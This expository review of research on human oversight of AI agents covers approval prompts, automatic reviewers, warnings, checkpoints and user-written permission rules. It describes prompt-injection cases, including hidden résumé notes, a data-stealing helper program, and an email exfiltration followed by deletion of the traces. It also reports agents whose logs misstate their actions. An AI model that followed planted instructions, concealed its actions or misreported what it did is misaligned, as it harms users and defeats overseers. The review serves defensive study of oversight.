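Google reduced the number of warnings Chrome users saw by changing a default, without asking users to do anything. Chrome had remembered a user's decision to proceed past a certificate warning only until the browser restarted, a rule its engineers chose because it was easy to build. In *A Week to Remember* (2016), Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned Chrome users to one of six rules, from the existing one to remembering the decision for three months, and recorded 1.6 million warnings. Users heeded 56% to 70% of warnings, depending on the rule. Chrome 45 then began remembering decisions for one week.

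Some of that range comes from how warnings are counted, as in the example of the nine visits, because a browser that stores decisions for longer shows fewer warnings to people who have already decided to ignore them. Users also benefit in practice, since facing fewer false alarms should leave them more attentive to the next warning. But a mistaken decision also lasts longer. Weinberger and Felt tried to limit this problem by making Chrome forget the exception as soon as the site presented a valid certificate. An allow rule in a coding assistant involves the same tradeoff, but it often has no expiry date and no comparable event to show that it is out of date.

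Microsoft went further with macros, small programs inside Office documents that criminals had long used to install malware. Office used to show a bar with a button to enable macros, and attackers wrote documents that gave users reasons to click it. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default and show a bar without that button. Users can still unblock a file through its properties, and administrators can set their own policy. Microsoft paused the rollout that July after customers complained, then resumed it within weeks.

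The security company Proofpoint reported in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Much of the fall came before Microsoft's default block on macros in downloaded files had reached most users, so attackers seem to have reacted to the company's announcements. Over the same period, campaigns that used Windows shortcuts or container files, such as disk images and archives, rose by nearly 175%. Office relies on a tag from Windows to recognize downloaded files, and a document inside a disk image often lacked that tag. A shortcut could start a malicious program without any macro.

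Proofpoint's counts show that the default closed off a method attackers favored, but they don't show whether fewer people ended up with malware. Even so, the two-thirds change in those counts was larger than any effect of phishing training in the San Diego trial. Attackers moved to file types that the new rule did not cover instead of trying harder to persuade people to unblock documents.

### What carries over to assistants

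Habituation very likely carries over to approval prompts, since it is a general response to repetition and has appeared in brain activity, eye movements and actual decisions. Attention may well decline faster with these prompts. The students in the app-store experiment saw about five warnings a day, whereas Wang and colleagues note that a single request to restructure code can trigger dozens of approval prompts. Michael and Roesner (2026) add in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that people tend to grant too much when prompts overwhelm them.

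Chrome's success with the blue button is harder to transfer to approval prompts. Chrome shows a malware warning when it has evidence against a page, so it can recommend turning back. Most approval prompts appear because an action belongs to a category that might be risky, and the user wants most of those actions. Making "refuse" the obvious choice on every prompt would mainly obstruct people's work. The technique suits the rarer case in which an automatic reviewer has already found something suspicious.

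Delegation also changes the decision. Someone who sees a browser warning chose the page and knows why they wanted it, but an assistant's user sees a step that the assistant chose. The user is often doing something else and has to work out what the step is for before judging whether it is safe. Refusing may also stall a task that the user delegated to avoid thinking about the details.

The content of an AI agent's prompts is also harder to judge. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions with fixed meanings, yet most people could not explain the few that Felt and colleagues asked about. Michael and Roesner point out that an AI agent can take an arbitrary range of actions and behaves unpredictably. Two prompts that look alike may authorize very different things, so experience with earlier prompts helps less than it did on a phone.

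The lesson from defaults applies more directly to AI assistants than the lesson from warnings, because defaults don't depend on user attention. An assistant can block connections to unknown servers just as Office blocks downloaded macros, though attackers will then look for a server that the rule permits. But most people never needed macros in files from strangers, so Microsoft could block them with little disruption, whereas many people want an assistant so that it will read messages from strangers and act on them.

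## Experiments on whether people refuse dangerous actions

Browser warnings and phone permissions give only indirect evidence about how people respond to an AI assistant's requests. A few research teams have tested this directly by having people supervise an assistant and arranging for something to go wrong. Anthropic ran by far the largest of these experiments.

### One dangerous command per session

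Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

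The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, the margin of error on the human figure is about two percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap.

Hiding the experiment's purpose from participants makes the human results more realistic, because someone using an assistant at work gets no warning that a dangerous command is coming.

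The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's block rate stayed flat over a session. Approval fatigue probably accounts for much of the fall, but the group with 50 or more prompts may also have included more careless testers from the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people, and testers who approve everything at a glance get through more prompts than those who read them. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how it chose when to show the dangerous command.

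### What the testers added to the reviewer

Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. Together with the totals, these counts determine the rest of the table.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

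Asking these testers to approve everything the reviewer lets through would reduce the number of dangerous commands that go ahead from 116 to 110, and the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. It would also interrupt people with extra prompts all day.

If the reviewer's errors and the testers' errors were independent, the testers would have refused 13.6% of the reviewer's 116 misses, or about 16. They refused 6 (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked. Because 6 is a small number, the testers' true refusal rate on the reviewer's misses could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but that whole range is below 13.6%.

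This is most likely because some dangerous commands look ordinary to both people and models. Willison describes a software package whose instructions tell the assistant to run a helper program before the tests, but the helper steals data. He doubts that any version of the automatic reviewer could stop this. A person reading the confirmation prompt would also see a routine setup step.

The reviewer's 116 misses may also have come from just a few commands shown to many testers. If so, they would be better evidence about those commands than about errors in general. Anthropic gives no breakdown by command.

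The testers in the table answered every prompt themselves. People who saw only a few doubtful cases would be less tired, but even if they had refused the 116 actions the reviewer missed at the 17% rate of fresh testers, they would have stopped only about 20 of them.

Letting people overrule the reviewer carries a larger risk. If the testers had had the final say on the 937 blocked commands and answered as they did in the experiment, 800 would have run. They would probably have been more careful if they had known that the reviewer had blocked the commands, since people turned back at most browser warnings that a site was dangerous. The experiment did not test this, although Claude Code does sometimes ask the user for permission after a block.

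The published results cover only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100% on them and be useless, so neither the 89% nor the human figure of 13.6% can be properly interpreted without a false-alarm rate. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, most of which are harmless. If the testers refused harmless commands about that often, they were even worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones than the 13.6% suggests.

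### How far the result applies to real work

Anthropic published the experiment in the article announcing that the automatic reviewer would become the default on several plans a week later, so it had an interest in the result. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which makes the human figure somewhat more independent, but Anthropic decided what to test and what to publish. A modest bias in the choice of commands could shift either figure by several points, though it would be much harder for such a bias to produce a 75-point gap, especially with commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous.

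The testers were not working on their own projects. Developers working on their own code have more to lose from a deleted folder and know better which folders matter, so the refusal rate at work could be well above 13.6%. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces. This matters because a person who can't read a shell command has little basis for refusing it.

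The experiment only replaced one command with a dangerous one. In a prompt injection, an attacker can also choose an action that fits the user's task and surround it with a plausible explanation, which should make it harder to refuse. At least under similar conditions, people would therefore probably refuse well-disguised attacks less than 13.6% of the time. The reviewer's 89% may also be too high for such attacks. Willison accepts that the reviewer is better than constant approval prompts, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about injection.

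### Harmful requests that look like part of the task

*Invisible Ink Threats* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studied injected actions that seem minor and resemble normal steps in the user's task. When the assistant detected something suspicious, it could ask a user whether to continue. A language model told to act like a novice played this user.

Zhang and colleagues report that the simulated novice approved between 73.5% and 83.3% of the malicious requests in seven of their eight results, and 54.5% in the other. To check the simulation, they showed the same requests to three people without expert knowledge, who approved 77.1%, 68.5% and 74.3% of them.

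Three people are far too few to estimate how often users in general would approve such requests. Similar averages also don't show that the simulated novice is a good stand-in for a person, because it may approve different requests. The three people refused between 23% and 32% of the time, more often than Anthropic's testers, even though the actions were less obviously harmful. This may be because they were answering questions about suspicious actions and had no coding task to finish.

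Surprisingly, attacks succeeded more often when the assistant could ask the simulated novice than when it could not. The attack success rate was higher in all eight comparisons, by an average of about 8 percentage points. For GPT-5.1 in one environment, it doubled from 21.2% to 42.4%.

An ordinary approval prompt should not make attacks succeed more often. If software shows a prompt before an action that would otherwise go ahead, a careless "yes" leaves the user no worse off than having no prompt. But an assistant that is already suspicious may refuse on its own, and the option to ask lets it pass the decision to someone less suspicious. Zhang and colleagues think that the user's approval then makes the planted instruction seem legitimate. Part of the increase in successful attacks may be chance, because they chose combinations of model and environment in which attacks had done relatively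 badly, and unusually low scores tend to rise in a second test. Still, a vendor that trains its assistant to ask when in doubt should check that the assistant does not become less willing to refuse.

People can also agree to something harmful because it is buried in text they rarely read. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), 39 people recruited online completed tasks on websites with planted attacks, working without an assistant. The researchers had told them to avoid privacy violations, yet 38 accepted a privacy policy that contained malicious instructions. The personal data belonged to a fictional character, so the participants had little to lose, and almost nobody reads privacy policies. Short approval prompts may work better, but the result suggests that adding more detail to them may not make them safer.

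Researchers often design better approval prompts without testing them on users. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes a more trustworthy approval prompt for browser agents and tests it against attack pages, but defers a study of how often people catch attacks and how quickly they tire.

### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

Companies, like attackers, try to steer assistants. They design web pages that push visitors toward choices they would not otherwise make, for example by checking a data-sharing box in advance. These designs are called dark patterns. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, compared how people handled dark patterns alone and while overseeing an agent.

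The 22 participants each completed 16 tasks on imitation shopping, social media and video sites, and each site contained one type of dark pattern. They did eight tasks themselves. For the other eight, they watched a recording of Operator, an earlier browser agent from OpenAI, and could pause the recording or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions. Letting the recording continue counted as approval. The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

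Across the 16 types, participants avoided an average of 72% of the dark patterns when working alone and about 85% when overseeing the agent. In a separate test, *SusBench* (2025) reports a similar rate of 67.5% for 29 people working alone, and 68.3% for the best agent. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Each rate comes from only about 11 people.

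Operator itself accounts for some of the success. When Tang and colleagues tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user at the other five, so those five are the best evidence of what the person contributed.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
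| Trick question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

The average for these five rose from 33% to 54%. Supervision therefore seems to have helped in the cases that mattered, but participants still let nearly half of these manipulations through. They did worst when the page hid something or made an unnecessary step look normal. One participant accepted forced registration because many websites require an account.

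Participants often avoided a dark pattern without recognizing it. They grew suspicious when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and ended the task. This was sensible, but they lost nothing by stopping, whereas someone who wants the item in the shopping cart has a reason to let the agent continue. Participants also watched a recording without the waits that might lead people to look away from a live agent.

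Tang and colleagues found that participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and ignored the rest of the page. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Such narrow attention would also matter in a prompt injection, because the planted text may be in a part of the page that the user never looks at.

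The display, which showed the agent's written plan next to the live web page, made supervision harder. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions, and thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants also felt less in control. They were happy to let the agent fill in forms, but they wanted to make purchases and other consequential decisions themselves. Some objected when the agent chose between several reasonable products without asking.

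### Why supervisors fail to notice mistakes

A person can refuse an action only after noticing that something is wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked about it, so when they failed at those points, it was often because they didn't recognize the problem. Studies of agents that make ordinary mistakes help explain why problems are hard to recognize, although these studies don't involve an attacker trying to hide anything.

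In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that shows its plan and each action and asks for approval before irreversible steps. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a person was involved.

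In another task, a participant ordering pizza added two side dishes. The agent's log listed all three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Users can easily make the same mistake with approval prompts, because they usually read a description of the action and don't check it against anything else.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. A sample of 12 can't rule out a modest gain in accuracy. In an earlier round of the research, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An attacker could exploit this by giving the agent a plausible reason for a harmful step.

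In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements for dividing the work between person and agent. Plan-based arrangements were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but participants were not correspondingly better at correcting problematic actions once they became visible. Plan approval may therefore reduce the number of bad actions that reach the user without making the user much better at stopping the rest. Whether participants intervened also depended partly on whether they could tell that a risky moment called for their judgment.

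*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in programming. Each of the 36 participants completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it contained a defect that passed the checks. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the study had results.

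This is almost three times the refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment. The participants had several minutes for each task and could read the code, test it and question the agent, whereas a permission prompt interrupts someone doing something else. Participants who fixed a hidden defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show how much longer people would need to notice one.

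Programming skill appeared to help, unlike in the browser data, where Linux users clicked through more phishing warnings. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An organization that gives approval decisions to its most frequent AI users may therefore gain little unless those users also understand the work.

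Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had fixed the hidden defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Users who feel sure they would have noticed a dangerous command may therefore be wrong, and asking them whether they read prompts carefully will not show whether they would have. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative. People who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other generally said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they succeeded.

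Participants also fixed a larger share of the hidden defects, 51% instead of 28%, once the researchers had shown them the results of their work after the first three tasks, though practice may explain some of the increase. Users of approval prompts rarely get comparable feedback, because a data theft may leave no visible sign and so give them no reason to reconsider the approval that allowed it.

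Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. The 11 cases came from six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

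If alertness fades this quickly, most experiments overstate how often people would catch a real attack, because participants encounter problems so often. The agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*, and every website that Tang and colleagues built was manipulative. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the user's request. Anthropic's testers faced only one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts, but someone who uses an assistant every day may approve thousands of harmless actions before encountering an attack.

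## Experiments on changing the warning, the timing or the rules

People often approve dangerous actions when they see only an ordinary approval prompt. Researchers have tested whether people supervising an assistant make better decisions when they get a more forceful warning, an explanation of what an action will do, a prompt at a different moment or the chance to decide in advance. Clearer information helped the most, while letting users write their own rules weakened protection in the one experiment that tested it.

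### Warning people about a hijacked assistant

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, built a platform called HAT-Lab, where people work with assistants that an attacker has already compromised. They recruited 303 people online, mostly frequent AI users, and gave each person three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or comparing ride fares. The researchers presented the tasks as ordinary work, but each one contained an attack. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé exaggerated the candidate's qualifications. In another, a doctored description of a booking tool made the assistant add $10 to a competitor's fare.

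Each participant saw one kind of warning. Some got a single notice at the start, and others saw a small icon and a reminder beside every response. The rest had to acknowledge a dialog box before continuing when the assistant produced suspicious output.

Afterward, participants answered whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and the researchers counted "unsure" as noticing. The rate was 8.6% with the one-time notice, 20.0% with the constant reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. Fewer could describe the attack correctly: 2.7% with the one-time notice and, it seems, 17.2% with the alert. (Li and colleagues call both of these noticing rates in one passage, but elsewhere they give 2.7% as the rate of correct identification.)

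The alert worked better than the notice, but three times out of four, people reported nothing odd even right after a dialog box had warned them about suspicious output. A real product would also need a detector to trigger the alert, and the detector would make mistakes. The study had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether the one-time notice had any effect. It probably had very little, since only 24% of the people who got it said they had seen it.

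Li and colleagues measured how many people noticed a problem, but not how many would have stopped the assistant. Someone who finds an email slightly odd may still let it go out, so the 25% isn't comparable with the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused.

The paper is inconsistent about how many people saw each warning. Its method description lists groups of 101, 103 and 99, but two results tables list 183, 60 and 60. The tables are more likely to be right, because their group sizes produce the overall noticing rate of 14.1%, while those in the method description would produce about 18%. If so, only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so the results for individual tasks are imprecise.

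Those results still suggest that an alert is useful when a user who stops to look can find the problem quickly. In the web search task, a planted page disabled the assistant's search tool and made it invent citations, which a user could discover by opening one. The noticing rate was 9.8% with the one-time notice and 50% with the alert. In the cover letter task, hidden text made the assistant write "Universität" for "University", which a user could spot by reading the letter. The noticing rate was 6.3% with the notice and 40% with the alert.

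In the email task, the rate rose only from 9.3% to 15%. The assistant had collected personal information from other messages, sent it to the attacker, and then deleted both the attacker's email and its own reply, so an interrupted user had almost nothing left to inspect. Li and colleagues conclude that an alert should interrupt people and also make checking easy. For email, asking before the message is sent, while the recipient and contents are still on the screen, would make more sense. But evidence alone may not be enough. Dissanayake and colleagues saw some programmers run checks that produced evidence of a defect and then misread that evidence.

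Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants with every kind of warning. With the one-time notice, they detected 6.8% of attacks, compared with 9.6% for the others. In a programming task where the assistant recommended a malicious software package, no expert noticed the attack, while 8.1% of the others did. Li and colleagues think the experts concentrated on the quality of the assistant's work and assumed it had been produced honestly. They may be right, but the overall gaps are only three or four percentage points, in groups of 21 to 114 people. Chance could easily produce gaps that small, so it is safer to conclude that expertise did not help.

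Neither confidence nor high stakes made participants more likely to notice attacks. Those who had said beforehand that they were good at spotting problems noticed 8.0% of attacks, and less confident participants noticed 8.9%. Participants rated the medical task, in which hidden text inflated a patient's depression score, as the most serious of the nine, but they noticed 7.3% of the attacks in it.

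People who missed the attack often said they trusted AI more afterward, especially if they had seen the constant reminder or the alert. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected, and one said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Part of the increase in trust may have come from the task seeming to go well. Even so, a vendor can't assume that an ineffective warning is harmless, because it may make the user more willing to approve the next action.

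The alert group's high pleasantness rating, 4.59 out of 5, came from people who had missed the attack, while those who noticed it gave 3.96. The high rating therefore gives little support to Li and colleagues' argument that people welcome useful interruptions. *Safety Nudges* (2026) also found that people can like a warning without acting on it. When real-time warnings were added to AI chats, users rated the ones about overconfident answers as helpful 80% of the time. Yet most conversations continued without any response to the warning, and direct scrutiny of the answers did not increase significantly.

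Li and colleagues recommend using HAT-Lab itself as a simulator for security training. Among people who received the reminder or the alert and noticed an attack, more than 90% said they would be more cautious in future. They may not follow through, though. The large trial of phishing training at UC San Diego Health found that training changed behavior very little.

### Showing what an action will do

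An alert tells users that something may be wrong, but they have to find the problem themselves. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that give users more help with this. In their main example, a user asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the assistant to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, report.csv, and then ask to send it to the auditor. The request looks fine in an ordinary prompt because the user has approved the auditor as a recipient and nothing on the screen shows where the file's contents came from.

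Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four prompt designs. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added exact details such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the assistant had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but highlighted the steps that mattered and stated their combined effect in plain words. For the invoices, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user had to judge whether that was allowed.

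| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

People refused about 31 percentage points more of the unsafe requests with the last design than with the plainest one, but only 6 points more of the legitimate requests. The extra information therefore helped people tell unsafe requests from legitimate ones.

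Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence probably helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After statistical adjustment, stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Stating it made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, perhaps because one sentence can't convey a long chain. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either design.

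Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people check an agent's finished answers using three kinds of summary. People found the most errors with a summary organized around the task's specification and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. This fits the idea that users judge an outcome better when they can compare it with what they asked for, but the study was too small to confirm it.

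Better prompts take longer to answer. At the median speeds in Hossain and colleagues' study, 50 decisions would take about 14 minutes with the plainest prompt and 28 minutes with the one that stated consequences. Few people would accept that delay for every command, so the slower prompt is best suited to a small number of important actions. The study also overstates how well all four designs would work in ordinary use, because half of its requests were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

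The consequence stated in a warning also has to be true. If the assistant wrote the statement, an attacker who had hijacked the assistant could falsify it. Hossain and colleagues therefore take the facts from separate software that records each action and tracks which files went into which other files. In a test without human participants, this monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Users never see the violations it misses, and a confident but incorrect statement could mislead them more than no statement.

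When Hossain and colleagues let the monitor block actions by itself, successful attacks on one model fell from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 of 120 to 100. No prompt in the user study stopped nearly as large a share of attacks, though the two tests used different cases and the monitor had a complete record of the assistant's actions. When parts of the record were missing, blocking every uncertain case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%.

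### Asking midway through a task or before it starts

Most approval prompts appear just before a single action, but the time-saving checks that Zhou and colleagues designed cover a longer stretch of work. To develop them, the researchers first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. These users typically looked at the result, searched the steps for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. The most frequent mistake was an action that did not match the agent's description of it. In one case, the activity list recorded a click on July 4, while the screenshot showed July 9.

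The researchers' model compares the expected time for this whole sequence when checks are in different places. If each step succeeds with probability p, then n steps in a row succeed with probability pⁿ. At 91% per step, a 12-step task has about a 32% chance of finishing without an error. For each possible checkpoint, the model adds the time the check takes, the expected time to find and redo work after an error, and the expected time for the rest of the task. To calculate the expected time for finding and redoing work, it takes each step where the first error might have occurred and weights the time needed by the probability of an error there. The calculation starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backward.

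The model puts checks close together where the agent is unreliable. In one five-step example, the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% or 90%. Once the user has verified the first step, the best plan is to check after steps two, three and five.

In the experiment, 48 participants supervised shopping, image editing and a cooking game, in which the researchers had planted errors. Midway checks shortened a task by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each check took 38% less time than a single check at the end, because people had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the midway checks.

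The model ignores irreversible harm and treats errors as random, whereas an attacker can choose which step to corrupt. It also assumes that everything before an approved checkpoint is correct. In the invoice example, a user might approve the work after the assistant creates report.csv, which looks like a normal working file, and then examine only the email at the next checkpoint, and neither check would reveal the problem. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is, which would suit security better.

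With plan approval, users make their decision before the assistant starts work. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying by credit card, and studied the effects of involving them in planning, execution or both. Involvement helped people repair flawed plans and correct mistakes as the assistant worked, but in some tasks it made the plan worse. It also took considerable mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions. It did not make their trust match whether the outcome was correct, and the researchers suspect that plausible plans misled them.

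Plan approval is also limited against prompt injection because the assistant often reads the planted text only after the user has approved the plan. An accurate plan to "read new messages and draft replies" does not show what those messages contain. Approval can still help if software then restricts the assistant to the plan. It is more directly useful when the plan itself shows that the assistant would overreach, and Claude Code's users do reject many plans.

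### Letting users write the rules

Users can also avoid tired or hurried decisions by making them in advance. Ting Yan compared this approach with two others in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages, permanently deleting an old timesheet and posting publicly that the user was traveling.

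One group chose whether to allow or deny each action. For a second group, a model had already reviewed the actions, allowing eight and sending ten to the user, including all seven that were overreach. The remaining participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

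| | Approve every action | Automatic review plus prompts | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The standing rules blocked only 97 of 245 overreaching actions, mainly because most of the rules left the decision to the participants. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, 16 were "never" rules and 10 were "allow" rules. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules referred the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133.

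People who wrote rules approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, while people who decided on every action approved only 40%. This difference is harder to explain. Some of it could arise because someone firmly opposed to an assistant reading private messages could choose "never" and so would not see a prompt to refuse. But even with the automatic decisions included, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead in the rule-writing group. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with safety, so they relaxed, but the experiment did not test this. Yan recruited some of this group after the original random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

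Participants also sometimes went against preferences they had stated before the simulated day, when they answered questions about the same kinds of action. In 56 cases, a participant saw a prompt for something they had said the assistant should never do, and in 24 of those they approved it.

Stricter rules would have helped only to a degree. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked nothing useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule, while 23 chose "ask". If all 35 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 54% of overreach, slightly less than the people who were asked to approve each action. Participants could not know in advance which actions a rule would cover, and the "never" rules they did write blocked 11 necessary actions.

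The automatic review provides a small test of whether people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts. It removed eight harmless prompts and kept all seven that mattered, but the share of overreach that people refused fell from 59.6% to 53.9%. The decline may well be due to chance, but there was no sign of the increase we would expect if fewer prompts reduced approval fatigue. However, sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up even in the group with 18 prompts, and the result is weak evidence about a full day's work.

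### Why people refused so much more often than coding testers

In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve every action refused overreach more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. No study has compared the two settings directly, so any explanation of the difference is an inference.

The wording of the prompts probably mattered more than their number. "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" is easy to understand, whereas a shell command takes effort to read even for people who know how, and means little to anyone else. The overreach was also easy to see, since nobody had asked for a lounge pass. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts and some of Anthropic's testers saw more than 50, but this can't be the main reason for the difference, because testers early in their sessions still refused only about 17%.

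The two groups also had different tasks. Yan told participants to make decisions as if they were supervising a new assistant, so answering prompts was their whole task, whereas prompts interrupted the coding testers' work. Yan's participants also far more often had a reason to refuse.

The results from Hossain and colleagues fit this explanation. Their volunteers' only task was also to judge a few requests, half of them unsafe, yet with the plainest prompt they refused only 45% of the unsafe ones. Many of the violations depended on earlier steps that the prompt did not show.

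Overreach isn't always harmful or unwelcome, either. Among people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it post about the trip. Excluding the phone call, their refusal rate would have been about 68%. A well-disguised injection would look more like the phone call than the post. Plain prompts should still work better than raw commands, but a vendor that adopts them shouldn't expect users to catch 60% of such attacks.

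### Designing prompts that people can answer

A vendor can start by describing an action's effects instead of showing the raw command. A confirmation prompt should name the files that will be deleted, the person who will receive a message or the amount that will leave an account. Hossain and colleagues also propose quoting the user's original instruction word for word and checking the action again if its details change after approval.

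The most informative prompts took about half a minute to answer, so people stop using them if an assistant shows too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzed 290 problem reports and found that automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them. Some of those users had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Hossain and colleagues suggest that when software can't tell whether an action is a violation, it should ask the user and state what evidence is missing.

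When settings offer "ask" between "allow" and "never", "ask" looks like the cautious choice. Yan recommends showing people examples of the confirmation prompts an "ask" rule will produce before they choose it, and also offering narrower rules. For example, after a user has approved several messages to the same colleague, the assistant could propose allowing messages to that colleague while still asking about new recipients.

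Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a real preference. A system that learns from these approvals would turn a tired user's inattention into a permanent permission. Yan's version of such a system asks the user to confirm the new rule, which helps only if the user reads that prompt more carefully than the earlier ones. Giving the rules an expiry date or restricting them to actions the user can undo would limit the damage from a mistake.

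For reversible actions, Yan suggests replacing the prompt with a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by an option to undo. This would work for moving a file to the trash but would be a poor choice for sending data to a stranger, because a user who looked away for a few seconds would lose the only chance to stop it. Salerno and colleagues also want prompts to make clear whether an action is reversible.

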